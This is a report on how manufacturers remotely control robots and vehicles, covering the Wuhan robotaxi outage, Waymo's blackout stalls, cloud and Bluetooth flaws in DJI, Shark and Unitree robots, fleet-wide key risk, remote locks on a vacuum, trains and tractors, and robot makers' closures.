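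A traffic officer said in a video by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, cited by Reuters, that at least 100 cars stopped. Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, puts the fleet at about 400 driverless cars in Wuhan, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000. On these figures, roughly a tenth to a quarter of the fleet stopped.

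The doors opened, but this was little help to passengers stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with vehicles passing on both sides. *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes one passenger, a Mr Lu, whose car stopped on an elevated road among speeding trucks. The SOS button did not help him, and the system cut off his calls from the rear-seat screen. At around 10 p.m., after nearly two hours by his account, the car drove itself to the shoulder. He was still afraid to get out because he didn't know where he could walk, so he called the police, who arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m. By his timing, the car stopped almost an hour before the first call that police recorded, so either he overestimated the wait or the trouble began earlier than the official account suggests.

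Another passenger who pressed the same button reached an employee, who said that staff were on their way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. The screen had shown that they would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger got out alone. A different passenger told Chinese media that the system disconnected several SOS calls and that it took more than twenty attempts to reach customer service by phone, as the Chinese news site iFeng reports in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A call button works only if enough people are free to answer and someone can drive to the car, and when the whole service fails, the operator runs out of people to do either.

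Police gave only a preliminary finding of "system failure" as the cause. They said that all passengers had left the cars safely, that nobody was injured and that the investigation was continuing. In July, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" of stopping where they were. The article names no source for this. Customer service also told Mr Lu that the network was to blame, but industry insiders quoted in the HK01 story thought a safety self-check was more likely. A lost link alone also doesn't explain why most of the fleet wasn't affected, although many of the cars may have been parked.

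The two accounts of the damage also differ. The July article describes several rear-end collisions by drivers who could not avoid the stopped cars, as does the South Korean newspaper report *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026). The police statement that nobody was hurt is consistent with such collisions but does not confirm them.

If the lost-link explanation is right, the cars behaved as designed, and the design was wrong for an elevated highway. Mr Lu's car later drove itself to the shoulder, so a mechanical fault probably did not keep it in the lane. Either it needed something from the cloud before it could move, or its software did not try to reach the shoulder when the fault occurred. Restarting was also hazardous, because a passenger might have been climbing out.

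Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on April 1. By the end of the month, according to the Bloomberg report, China had stopped issuing new licences for self-driving cars, and three government bodies had told officials from cities with such services to carry out full checks. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that authorizations resumed in July. Passengers in three Wuhan districts could order cars again by August 3.

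The restart was partial. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a republished newspaper article, describes service on quieter suburban roads, where some users waited a long time without getting a car. An official at the city's transport bureau had promised on April 2 that the findings would become public, but according to the same article, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its repairs by early September. Baidu did change its user agreement. Since August 18, the agreement has listed network failures, interrupted communications, hacking and power cuts as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride, although they have no say in how the car responds to them.

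### Waymo's halts in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a little over three months before the Wuhan outage, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out its traffic lights. Robotaxis from Waymo, which Alphabet owns, stood at intersections with their hazard lights on. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet had just more than 800 cars, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, so some must have stopped repeatedly. Fire engines and buses got stuck behind the stopped cars, and people had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand.

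The insiders who discussed Wuhan said that Waymo's cars had also stopped under a minimum-risk strategy. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a different explanation. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. The blackout caused so many requests at once that replies were delayed, and cars waited in the road. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small.

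A heartbeat would not have caught this failure, because a car can have a working link to an office where every employee is busy. Suppose 40 employees can handle a total of 80 requests a minute, and the blackout raises demand to 100. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new request will take two and a half minutes to reach an employee. The same staff have time to spare on an ordinary day, when requests arrive independently. A power cut makes requests arrive together, which makes the staffing estimate wrong in the same way that bursts of lost signals make the estimate of false stops wrong.

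The city's emergency staff also had trouble getting through. Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the Department of Emergency Management, told city supervisors that her department had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that one employee had spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. People at the scene could see that a robotaxi blocking a fire engine had to move, but the people with the credential to move it were in another building, answering other calls. Waymo apologized to the supervisors and agreed with the city that first responders were having to remove too many disabled cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

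Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, though Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention lost connections in its account. Enough of the network evidently survived for Waymo to direct its fleet to pull over and park, and then to bring the cars back to their depots in waves. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, speculates that if all wireless communication had failed, the cars could not have received any remote help. An earthquake could cut off all wireless communication in a city, and a fleet that had to wait for a remote order to clear the streets would then stay where it was.

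In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, says the federal government should require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. More staff would shorten the queue, and a second control centre would help if the first one lost power, but neither would help a car with no signal. Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces the need for remote help, but it also gives employees fewer chances to catch the cars' mistakes.

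### China's rule on lost communications

China has since drafted a mandatory standard that may forbid the behaviour attributed to the cars in Wuhan. According to the July iFeng article, the June 2026 draft requires an automated driving system to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance with its own local software, rather than leave the problem to remote staff. A manufacturer would have to show that its cars can deal safely with a lost connection, which Baidu's cars reportedly could not do.

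Regulators approved the draft standard on July 30 as GB 44721-2026, after a public consultation that ran from June 17 to 24, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). It takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to the industry ministry's announcement, reproduced in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and the standard specifies when and how it must carry out a minimum-risk strategy. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance, so some form of the June clause probably survived, but the report does not establish its wording.

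A rule that required only local control would permit what happened in Wuhan, because a car can stop in its lane without remote help. iFeng reports that the draft calls for a "reasonable" strategy, so someone will have to decide whether stopping on an elevated highway is ever reasonable when the car can still reach the shoulder. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, Baidu's driving subsidiary helped draft the standard. The subsidiary has relevant experience, but it also has an interest in a definition that its cars can meet.

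The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles with high levels of automation, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), so it does not cover household robots. It also does not specify how soon a person should arrive when the local response fails. In Shanghai, measures in effect from October 30, 2026 require companies that test and demonstrate driverless vehicles to send staff to an immobilized vehicle within 15 minutes. The companies must normally have one remote safety officer for each vehicle, or one for every three with special approval. These details come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that was prepared with language models and warns that it is not authoritative. With one officer for every three vehicles, a fleet of 800 would need at least 267 officers on duty, which would make a backlog like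 San Francisco's much less likely but would cost the operator much of what it saves on drivers.

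## Manufacturer control over whole fleets

Baidu and Waymo can command hundreds of cars at once because every car connects to a service that the company runs. Home robots with a phone app usually work the same way, so their manufacturer can reach every robot it has sold. This puts the manufacturer in the best position to repair a dangerous fault, but one mistake can also put every customer at risk.

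### How a manufacturer reaches its robots

A home router normally blocks connections from outside, so the robot has to connect out itself and keep the connection open. The Romo, a robot vacuum with a camera and microphone from the Chinese drone maker DJI, contacts DJI's servers every three seconds. According to a Verge report, reposted by Digitpatrox as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, the robot sends its serial number, the rooms it is cleaning, the distance it has travelled and the obstacles it has met.

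*DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access*, by Kumari, explains that the server sorts these messages into channels and that each device should have access only to its own. The manufacturer writes the rules that keep customers out of each other's channels, and it can give itself wider access than any customer has. In principle, it can send any robot any command that the robot's software will carry out.

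A cloud service can also change what a robot does without sending it a command. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of 96 papers on the security of robots that run on large AI models, that a compromised cloud service may manipulate the information that reaches the model and so influence the robot's actions. For example, a false map could show a staircase as level floor.

Software updates are another route. Like remote commands, they need a signature, and whoever has the signing key can rewrite the software of every robot that accepts it. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that attackers can obtain the key material behind Unitree's updates, alter an update and have the robot accept it. The problem appeared to affect every product the company sold as of February 26, 2026. However, nobody had publicly documented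 a way to install an altered update on a robot without its owner's knowledge.

Support staff may also have a remote login that lets them diagnose a fault, look through the cameras or move the robot. An owner whose robot has frozen on the stairs will want them to have this access. The manufacturer decides how to limit it.

### Why the manufacturer should have this power

The manufacturer can see patterns that no household can. Suppose a faulty part makes a humanoid's arms jerk about once in every 1,000 years of use. A family will almost certainly never see it happen, and if they do, they will have nothing to compare it with. A manufacturer with 100,000 of these robots will receive about 100 reports a year. It can compare the logs, identify the faulty part and warn other owners before their robots fail.

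The manufacturer also employs people who know how the robot works. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* describes a team that reviews the company's code and tries to break into its products to test them. It also describes a reward program through which more than 300 outside researchers have reported possible flaws over nearly a decade. Few families could examine their robot's software even if the manufacturer let them.

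Central repairs also don't depend on customers paying attention. When two Eufy robot vacuums turned out to have security flaws, owners had to check their software version and update it if it was too old, according to a news item on the page of Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026). Some owners will never hear of such a warning. If 60% of the owners of 100,000 defective humanoids acted on a notice within a month, 40,000 robots would still be running with the defect, unless the manufacturer could halt the whole fleet itself.

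Waymo used its control over its whole fleet during the San Francisco blackout, when it directed its cars to pull over and park. The same order would be harder to give to household robots because they would be doing different things when it arrived, and some might be helping a person out of a chair. A fleet-wide halt therefore has to let each robot reach its own safe state first, and people who depend on their robots need other help until the manufacturer allows the robots to resume.

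For most customers, a manufacturer that can repair every robot is safer than one that can only send them a notice. This assumes that the manufacturer finds the fault, wants to fix it promptly and keeps other people out of the system it uses for repairs.

### One customer's login and 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding tool to write an app that logged in to DJI's servers with the token that proved he owned the vacuum. The servers accepted the token but did not limit it to his vacuum, so about 7,000 Romos in 24 countries responded to his app.

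Azdoufal demonstrated his access to a Verge reporter. In nine minutes his laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Portable power stations that used the same servers brought the total above 10,000 devices. The reporter then gave him the serial number of a colleague's Romo. Azdoufal correctly reported that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home in another country.

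Azdoufal also said he could steer the robots and use their cameras and microphones, and that he had tested this with a friend. The reporter did not see him do this to a stranger's vacuum, because DJI had blocked that access before the demonstration. But the reporter did watch Azdoufal open the video from his own Romo without entering its security PIN, and DJI later acknowledged that the flaw could in theory have given outsiders live video from customers' homes.

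DJI's servers checked who Azdoufal was but not which robots he was allowed to use. Engineers call the first check authentication and the second authorization. DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the messages between the robots and its servers, but encryption only protects messages from people outside the connection, and Azdoufal could read them because he had a valid login.

The repair shows the advantage of central control. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) quotes DJI's statement that it released fixes on February 8 and 10, 2026, and that customers did not have to do anything. By the next morning, Azdoufal's scanner could not reach any robots, including his own. If each owner had needed to install the fixes, some of the 7,000 vacuums would probably still be exposed.

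DJI's account also shows how much customers have to take on trust. About half an hour before the demonstration, the company told The Verge it had resolved the problem the previous week. It later explained that the first fix had not reached all its servers. Azdoufal doubts DJI's claim that its own staff found the flaw in late January. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries without saying publicly which one.

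Outsiders cannot easily check whether anyone spied on customers. DJI told The Verge that almost all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". It has since said that it found no evidence of misuse. Both statements may be true, but DJI keeps the server records, and customers would have had no obvious way of knowing if someone had accessed their cameras.

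The Romo also holds three security certifications. DJI does not say when it received them, but if the vacuum already had them in January, the testers missed a server flaw that let one customer reach everyone else's robot. A robot's certificate is weak evidence that the servers it connects to are secure, unless the testers examined those servers too.

### SharkNinja's slower repair

DJI fixed its servers about two weeks after it says it found the fault. The American appliance maker SharkNinja took much longer to repair a similar one. On March 1, 2026, a researcher known as tokay0 told the company that a digital certificate from one Shark vacuum could be used to command others, Tom's Hardware reports in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. SharkNinja acknowledged the report on March 12, said in late April that it was reviewing it, and promised in July to finish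 by July 10. He published his findings when that date passed without a repair.

An attacker who exploited the flaw could have watched live video, copied maps of homes and read Wi-Fi passwords, which the vacuums stored without encryption. Getting the certificate required physical access to one vacuum, which anyone could buy, but the rest of the attack worked over the internet. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the certificate to a skeleton key.

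In 24 hours, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region of Amazon's cloud. Of those devices, 673,816 responded in a way that suggested they could carry out such commands, but he warned that the true number of vulnerable vacuums was hard to estimate. He took over only vacuums he had bought himself, and Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anyone had attacked a customer.

SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware on July 21 that it had "completely addressed" the flaw. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) dates the repair to July 20, 141 days after the first report. SharkNinja only had to narrow the permissions in its own Amazon account, without updating the software on any vacuum, so the delay was not caused by the need to reach customers. Central control makes a quick repair possible, but the company still has to treat it as urgent, and in this case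 SharkNinja acted within days of the publicity.

Until then, an owner's best option was to take the vacuum offline. SharkNinja's *Connected Devices Privacy Notice* may have given owners false comfort. It states that camera images stay on the machine and that the company does not access them, but a company can keep that promise and still leave the camera open to someone else.

Tom's Hardware notes that failures like these have increased interest in vacuums that work entirely offline. Both faults were in the cloud, so an offline vacuum could not have had them. But a robot can also be vulnerable to someone nearby, and then the owner may need the manufacturer's help even more.

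### The weaknesses in Unitree's robots

In March 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote connection. Their findings appear in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the security group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!). The connection used a commercial service called CloudSail and opened automatically when the robot started, and Unitree had not asked owners whether they wanted it. It gave Unitree, and anyone else with the right key, complete control of the dog and a route into the owner's home or office network.

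Another fault let anyone who found a public web interface locate the dogs and watch live video from those that were online, without logging in, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

Unitree cancelled the CloudSail key within two days of the disclosure. Makris and Finisterre's advisory records an earlier warning to the company, in December 2023, about a suspected backdoor. Cancelling the key protected customers from anyone who had stolen it but left the connection in place, and Unitree could issue a new key at any time. AHA! therefore advised owners to disable the service themselves by logging in to the robot's onboard computer and typing commands, which few people who buy a robot dog as a companion could do.

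Makris and Finisterre, with Konstantin Severov, later found a different security flaw, which they named UniPwn, in four newer Unitree models: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Owners connect these robots to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, and Unitree had protected that step with the same built-in keys on every robot. Anyone within Bluetooth range who knew the keys could take complete control of the robot.

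The researchers told IEEE Spectrum (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025) that an infected robot could look for others nearby and take them over too. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, and they do not report any actual spread between robots. Such spread would matter most where many robots work close together, as in a warehouse. Makris was also worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun to test.

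AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) gives the dates of Unitree's response. The researchers contacted the company in May 2025. In July, Unitree indicated that a fix might take years. It then stopped replying, according to IEEE Spectrum. The researchers published their findings on September 20. On September 29, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On October 7, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not removed the flaw.

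A year later, in August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over the G1's education model, one of them starting over Bluetooth. The Hacker News could not verify that any software version fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026), but Unitree had fixed part of the problem on its servers in July by correcting the check that matches each account to its robot. Before that, according to Laflamme, an attacker could reach a G1 that belonged to someone else.

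DJI, SharkNinja and Unitree all repaired faults on their servers, though SharkNinja took months. Unitree's Bluetooth faults lasted longer because they were in the robots' own software, so the company had to write, test and distribute an update. Makris warned that an intruder using UniPwn could secretly stop a robot from installing new software, including such an update.

The UniPwn case also weakens the argument that a robot is safe if its manufacturer can't reach it. Cutting off Unitree would not have removed the shared Bluetooth keys, and it would have prevented the company from sending a fix. The US restriction on new foreign-made robots cites the Romo, UniPwn and CloudSail findings, but according to The Hacker News, it lets models already approved for sale keep receiving security patches until at least January 2029.

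### One shared key or 100,000 separate ones

A calculation shows why a key that opens a whole fleet is dangerous even if theft is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer has sold *N* = 100,000 robots and that each key has a *p* = 1% chance of being stolen in a given year.

If every robot has its own key and the thefts are independent, the manufacturer should expect 1,000 stolen robots a year. If one key opens them all, there is a 1% chance of losing 100,000 robots and a 99% chance of losing none, which also averages 1,000 a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the results tend to be from the average, is very different:

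separate keys: √(Np(1 − p)) = √990 ≈ 31

one shared key: N√(p(1 − p)) ≈ 9,950

With separate keys, there will be between 900 and 1,100 thefts in nearly every year. With a shared key, there will be none in most years, and the manufacturer may come to believe its security is excellent. But over ten years, it has a 9.6% chance of losing the entire fleet at least once.

The manufacturer could also divide the robots into groups and give each group its own key. The table compares the three arrangements.

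| Arrangement | Average stolen per year | Standard deviation | Chance of a year with no thefts | Robots lost with one key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key per robot | 1,000 | 31 | practically zero | 1 |
| 100 keys, each for 1,000 robots | 1,000 | 995 | 37% | 1,000 |
| One key for all | 1,000 | 9,950 | 99% | 100,000 |

Stealing a whole fleet at once does more damage than scattered thefts, even if the average number of robots stolen per year is the same. Suppose the manufacturer has 50 technicians who can each restore four robots a day. They can easily handle a thousand thefts spread over a year, which is about three a day. If all 100,000 robots are stolen at once, the same staff will need 500 days. The thief can also make the robots act together, for example to block every road in a district.

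Amazon's regions limited the Shark flaw in much the same way as the grouped keys, because a certificate worked only in the region it came from. But dividing a fleet helps only if the groups are small, and one region contained more than 1.5 million serial numbers.

It would be wrong to conclude that households should hold all the keys, because their keys aren't really independent. Families reuse passwords, fall for the same fake emails and own robots that run the same software. If ρ is the correlation between any two thefts, the standard deviation becomes:

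√(Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ])

A correlation of 1% raises it from 31 to about 995, the same as in the grouped arrangement. UniPwn is an extreme case, because robots belonging to thousands of unconnected owners all had the same built-in keys.

The calculation also assumes that a company loses its key as often as a family loses a password. A careful company should do much better, since it can keep the key in special hardware and watch for intruders. If its yearly risk were 0.1%, the average would fall to 100 stolen robots, though the standard deviation would still be about 3,160. But a thief has reason to work much harder for a key to 100,000 robots than for a key to one. Companies do lose credentials. In a survey by the security company Thales, 67% of organizations that had suffered attacks on their cloud systems cited credential theft (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to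 thousands of robot vacuums*). Thales sells protection against such attacks, and its figure does not show how often they succeed.

Nobody has measured the real probabilities for robots, so the calculation can't show whether manufacturers or households would lose fewer robots on average. It does show that a low average is not enough, so a manufacturer should also have to establish how many robots a thief could command with its most powerful key.

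A mistake can spread through a fleet as quickly as an attack. If a faulty update makes one robot in 1,000 fall on the first day, sending it to all 100,000 robots at once would cause about 100 falls. Sending it to 3,000 robots first would cause about three, with a 95% chance of at least one, so the manufacturer would probably learn of the fault before updating the rest. But when an update closes a security hole, the other 97,000 robots remain exposed while the manufacturer waits. It may reasonably apply an urgent repair to all its servers at once and still release new walking software in stages.

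### Employees who can see into the home

Some of a manufacturer's employees have access to its fleet. The Verge asked what would prevent a DJI employee from looking into strangers' homes, as Azdoufal could with help from an AI coding tool. DJI answered that it stored data from Romos in Europe on American servers. Finisterre replied that a server's location does not prevent employees in China from logging in to it. Azdoufal's access from Spain to devices on several continents supports Finisterre's point. Sims (2026), in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*, draws the same lesson about smart-home companies in general. None of these sources presents evidence that a DJI employee spied on anyone.

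The risk of abuse grows with the number of employees who have access. In an illustrative case where 200 people can open a robot's camera and each has a 0.1% chance of abusing that power in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%. With 20 people, it is about 2%. A vacuum maker can restrict camera access to a few engineers, but a company whose robots need remote human help with chores in thousands of homes needs many operators, and they can't do the work without seeing the room.

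1X's policy is that its staff operate a NEO remotely only at the owner's request. The policy does not address whether the company may halt or lock a NEO when the owner objects. This matters to a family that relies on the robot, and buyers should have the answer in writing before they pay. Boston Dynamics at least states in its contract when it may disable a Spot.

People in a control centre can operate Tesla's Optimus, while the user steers Unitree's H1 with a handheld joystick, according to two robotics researchers writing in Asia Times. Different people therefore hold the override. A joystick user is usually close enough to see a child walk in front of the robot, but an operator in a control centre depends on the cameras and the network, and the family may not know who that operator is. A company that can operate a robot remotely does not necessarily have the right to do so without permission,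 and it may not have promised to stop the robot when something goes wrong.

Remote operators may cause more injuries by accident than on purpose. The researchers in Asia Times point out that people react slowly and lose concentration, and they say operators seriously lack training. They recommend systems that monitor operators' attention, like those London has installed in heavy vehicles. They also report that the Go2 has automatic emergency cut-offs for overheating or a low battery, but that in one remote mode an operator has to trigger them. A robot should keep its automatic protections when a person takes control, because that person may not notice the problem.

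To guard against a dishonest operator, the robot itself should refuse a remote session until someone in the house approves it, and should keep a light on throughout the session. The approval should expire when the session ends, so that the operator needs new approval to connect again. The manufacturer could still remove this protection with an update, but if the employees who sign updates are not the ones who operate robots, one dishonest employee could not both remove the protection and operate the robot.

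The robot can also encrypt its video so that only the owner's phone can decrypt it. The company's staff then can't watch the video that passes through its servers, and a fault like DJI's would have given Azdoufal only unreadable video. When the owner asks for help, the phone can share a temporary key with one operator. But an owner who loses the phone may also lose the recordings. An owner who has collapsed can't approve a session, so the household needs to decide beforehand whether the manufacturer, a relative or an emergency service may look through the camera without the owner's approval.

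## When the manufacturer locks a robot or closes down

A manufacturer that can repair every robot it has sold can also disable them all. It may lock a machine deliberately, or end a cloud service that the machine needs. It may also go bankrupt, and then its servers either shut down or pass to whoever buys the company. Any of these can leave the owner with a robot that will not run, even though its motors and sensors still work.

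### The iLife vacuum

Harishankar Narayanan, a software engineer, found that his $300 iLife A11 robot vacuum was constantly sending data to distant servers. According to Polskie Radio, he blocked the addresses that collected the data but let the vacuum keep downloading updates. A few days later it stopped working. It ran normally at a service centre, then failed again after several days at home. 80 Level's *Programmer Discovers His Smart Vacuum Was Spying on Him* reports that this cycle continued until the centre refused further repairs because the warranty had expired.

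Narayanan then took the vacuum apart. A debugging port gave him full access without a password, and he found a program called rtty, which lets someone run any command on the machine remotely. The logs contained a command with the same timestamp as the shutdown. When he reversed the command and restarted the vacuum, it worked. He concluded that the manufacturer had disabled it remotely, and he now runs it without any link to the company.

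His findings show that the manufacturer could probably have switched off the vacuum, but not that anyone there did. Tom's Hardware accepts his explanation that the technicians removed the command when they reset the software, and that the vacuum then ran until it was back on a network that blocked the data servers. But the vacuum may have shut itself down after several days without contact, as one programmer suggested in a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage. That would be a heartbeat with a very long timeout, and nobody would have had to send a command.

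The overview of Narayanan's firmware notes on GitHub explains how he got into the vacuum but does not reproduce the logged command. Neither Polskie Radio nor 80 Level includes a reply from the company.

Restoring the original software on an A11 and keeping it off every network could help settle the matter. If the vacuum still shut down, the cause would be a rule inside it, since no command could have reached it. Such a rule would be less sinister than a deliberate punishment, but it would affect more people, because every A11 still in use would stop within days if the company closed its servers.

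Narayanan also warned that Xiaomi, Wyze and other brands sell vacuums based on the same hardware from the supplier 3irobotix. This doesn't show that those brands install the same remote access or would use it the same way.

### The trains that stopped at independent workshops

A lock can also work without any connection to the manufacturer. In Poland, the independent workshop SPS was servicing Impuls trains, made by Newag, when several of them would not start. RailTarget reports that when SPS tried to tow one out of the way with a working train, the working train stopped too. Another Impuls failed in very similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of its trains out of service, the Lower Silesian Railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced penalties of several thousand zloty a day, so it hired the hacker group Dragon Sector to find the cause.

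The hackers reported finding locks in the trains' software. One took effect when a train had stood still for too many days, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), and another used GPS to lock trains at independent workshops. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but RailTarget reports that 20,000 pages of production documentation did not mention one. Newag denies programming its trains to penalize customers for using other workshops.

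Railway Technology quotes Dragon Sector as saying that nobody can update the Impuls software over the internet or a mobile network. If Dragon Sector is right about the locks, someone must have installed them in person, at the factory or during a service. Keeping a robot offline protects its owner from a remote command, but not from a rule already in its software.

No court had ruled on the alleged locks when Spider's Web described the dispute in March 2026. Poland's competition office had opened an inquiry. Newag was suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two cities. In Warsaw it was seeking more than 6.4 million zloty over copyright and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk more than 5.1 million zloty, mainly over damage to its reputation. Security specialists regard the suits as an attempt to intimidate researchers.

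The copyright claim may depend on whether the hackers corrected an error. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (translate it back into readable code) to correct errors that affect its operation, including by disabling a function. Newag states in its suit that the hackers installed no modified software, which could help it argue that they corrected nothing and cannot rely on that ruling. But the same statement weakens its other argument, that outsiders who interfere with the code could endanger passengers.

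### Tractors that need the dealer's software

Farmers have had a similar problem with John Deere tractors, though it doesn't depend on a hidden lock. A mechanic who fits a new electronic part may have to pair it with the tractor through software before it will work. Some emissions faults also shut a tractor down until someone restarts it with the right tool. The FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, says that only Deere makes software that can do all these repairs and that the company reserved it for its authorized dealers, who therefore held the equivalent of a robot's release credential.

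The agency and five states sued in January 2025. Deere called the case baseless and argued that it could not monopolize repair services because it did not provide them directly, as CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* reports. The parties settled on July 8, 2026. The proposed order would require Deere to give farmers and independent workshops the same repair tools that its dealers have, on fair terms, for ten years. These include the tools for pairing parts and restarting a tractor after an emissions shutdown. The order takes legal effect only when a judge signs it.

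In April, Deere had agreed to settle a separate suit on behalf of more than 200,000 farmers by paying $99 million and making repairs easier. Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026) notes that the agreement included no finding of wrongdoing. The two settlements therefore change what Deere must do but don't establish that its earlier restrictions were illegal.

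The July settlement would be harder to apply to home robots. Deere must share a new repair tool once more than half of its American dealers have it. A robot manufacturer that does all its own repairs has no dealers, so a rule copied from this settlement would not help its customers. A rule for robots would have to list the functions that owners need, such as pairing a replacement arm or clearing a lock after an inspection.

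### When a lock is justified

Manufacturers have good reasons for some locks. A humanoid that has hit someone should stay off until the fault is found. A lock that makes a stolen robot useless discourages theft. Locks can also prevent dangerous tampering, since an owner who raises a robot's speed limit puts visitors at risk too. In Power Progress' *Deere, FTC settle farmer’s right to repair dispute* (2026), a Deere executive says the company wants to preserve equipment safety under the new arrangement.

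None of these reasons requires secrecy. The manual can state what triggers a safety lock and how to clear it, and the robot's screen can display the reason. The trigger should also relate to the danger. A worn brake is as dangerous in the manufacturer's workshop as in a competitor's, so safety cannot justify a lock that depends on the workshop's location. If Newag's trains did contain such a lock, its most likely purpose was to win repair work for Newag.

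Anti-theft locks are harder to open up because a published way around them would help thieves. The owner can still have a recovery code that works without the manufacturer, though the owner could lose it or a thief could find it. To guard against tampering, the manufacturer can lock the small safety controller that limits force and speed and leave the rest of the software open to repair.

If Narayanan is right, the lock in the iLife case had no such justification. A vacuum that cannot send its logs is no more likely to hurt anyone. The risk of missing security updates would not justify the lock either, because Narayanan had left the update servers open. Even if a heavy humanoid were running old software, the manufacturer could reduce its speed and warn the owner before locking it completely.

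### What owners kept when robot makers failed

The company that made Jibo, a tabletop companion robot that sold for about $900, ran out of money and sold its technology to an investment firm in 2018. The next year, the robots told their owners that the servers would soon shut down, leaving the robots able to do much less. The Japanese telecommunications group NTT bought the technology in 2020, and the robots' owners had no say in either sale.

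Embodied, the maker of a companion robot for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after an investor withdrew. Moxie needed cloud services to hold a conversation, so the closure threatened its main function. Embodied then released an update and free software called OpenMoxie, which let a family run a replacement server on its own computer. This gave families local control of the server, but a parent had to install the update in time, set up the server and pay another company for the language model, which still ran in that company's cloud. Few parents could do this without help.

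iRobot's bankruptcy was much gentler on customers. The maker of the Roomba had 42% of the US market for robot vacuums when it filed for bankruptcy on December 14, 2025, according to Fortune. Its buyer was Picea, a Chinese company that was already its main manufacturer and lender. WBUR (2025) reports that iRobot expected no disruption to its app. The cloud services on which its robots rely were also due to continue, according to *Roomba Maker iRobot Enters Bankruptcy*. On its Finnish website, iRobot told customers that all its products still worked and had full support.

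If Picea had broken up the company instead, Fortune expected that a Roomba would still clean, but without its app or cloud connection. One owner in the Hacker News discussion said that a Roomba they had never connected to the internet had worked for several years. Roombas differ from Moxie mostly in design. A Roomba has a start button and can navigate a room with its own sensors, whereas Moxie needed a remote server to answer a child.

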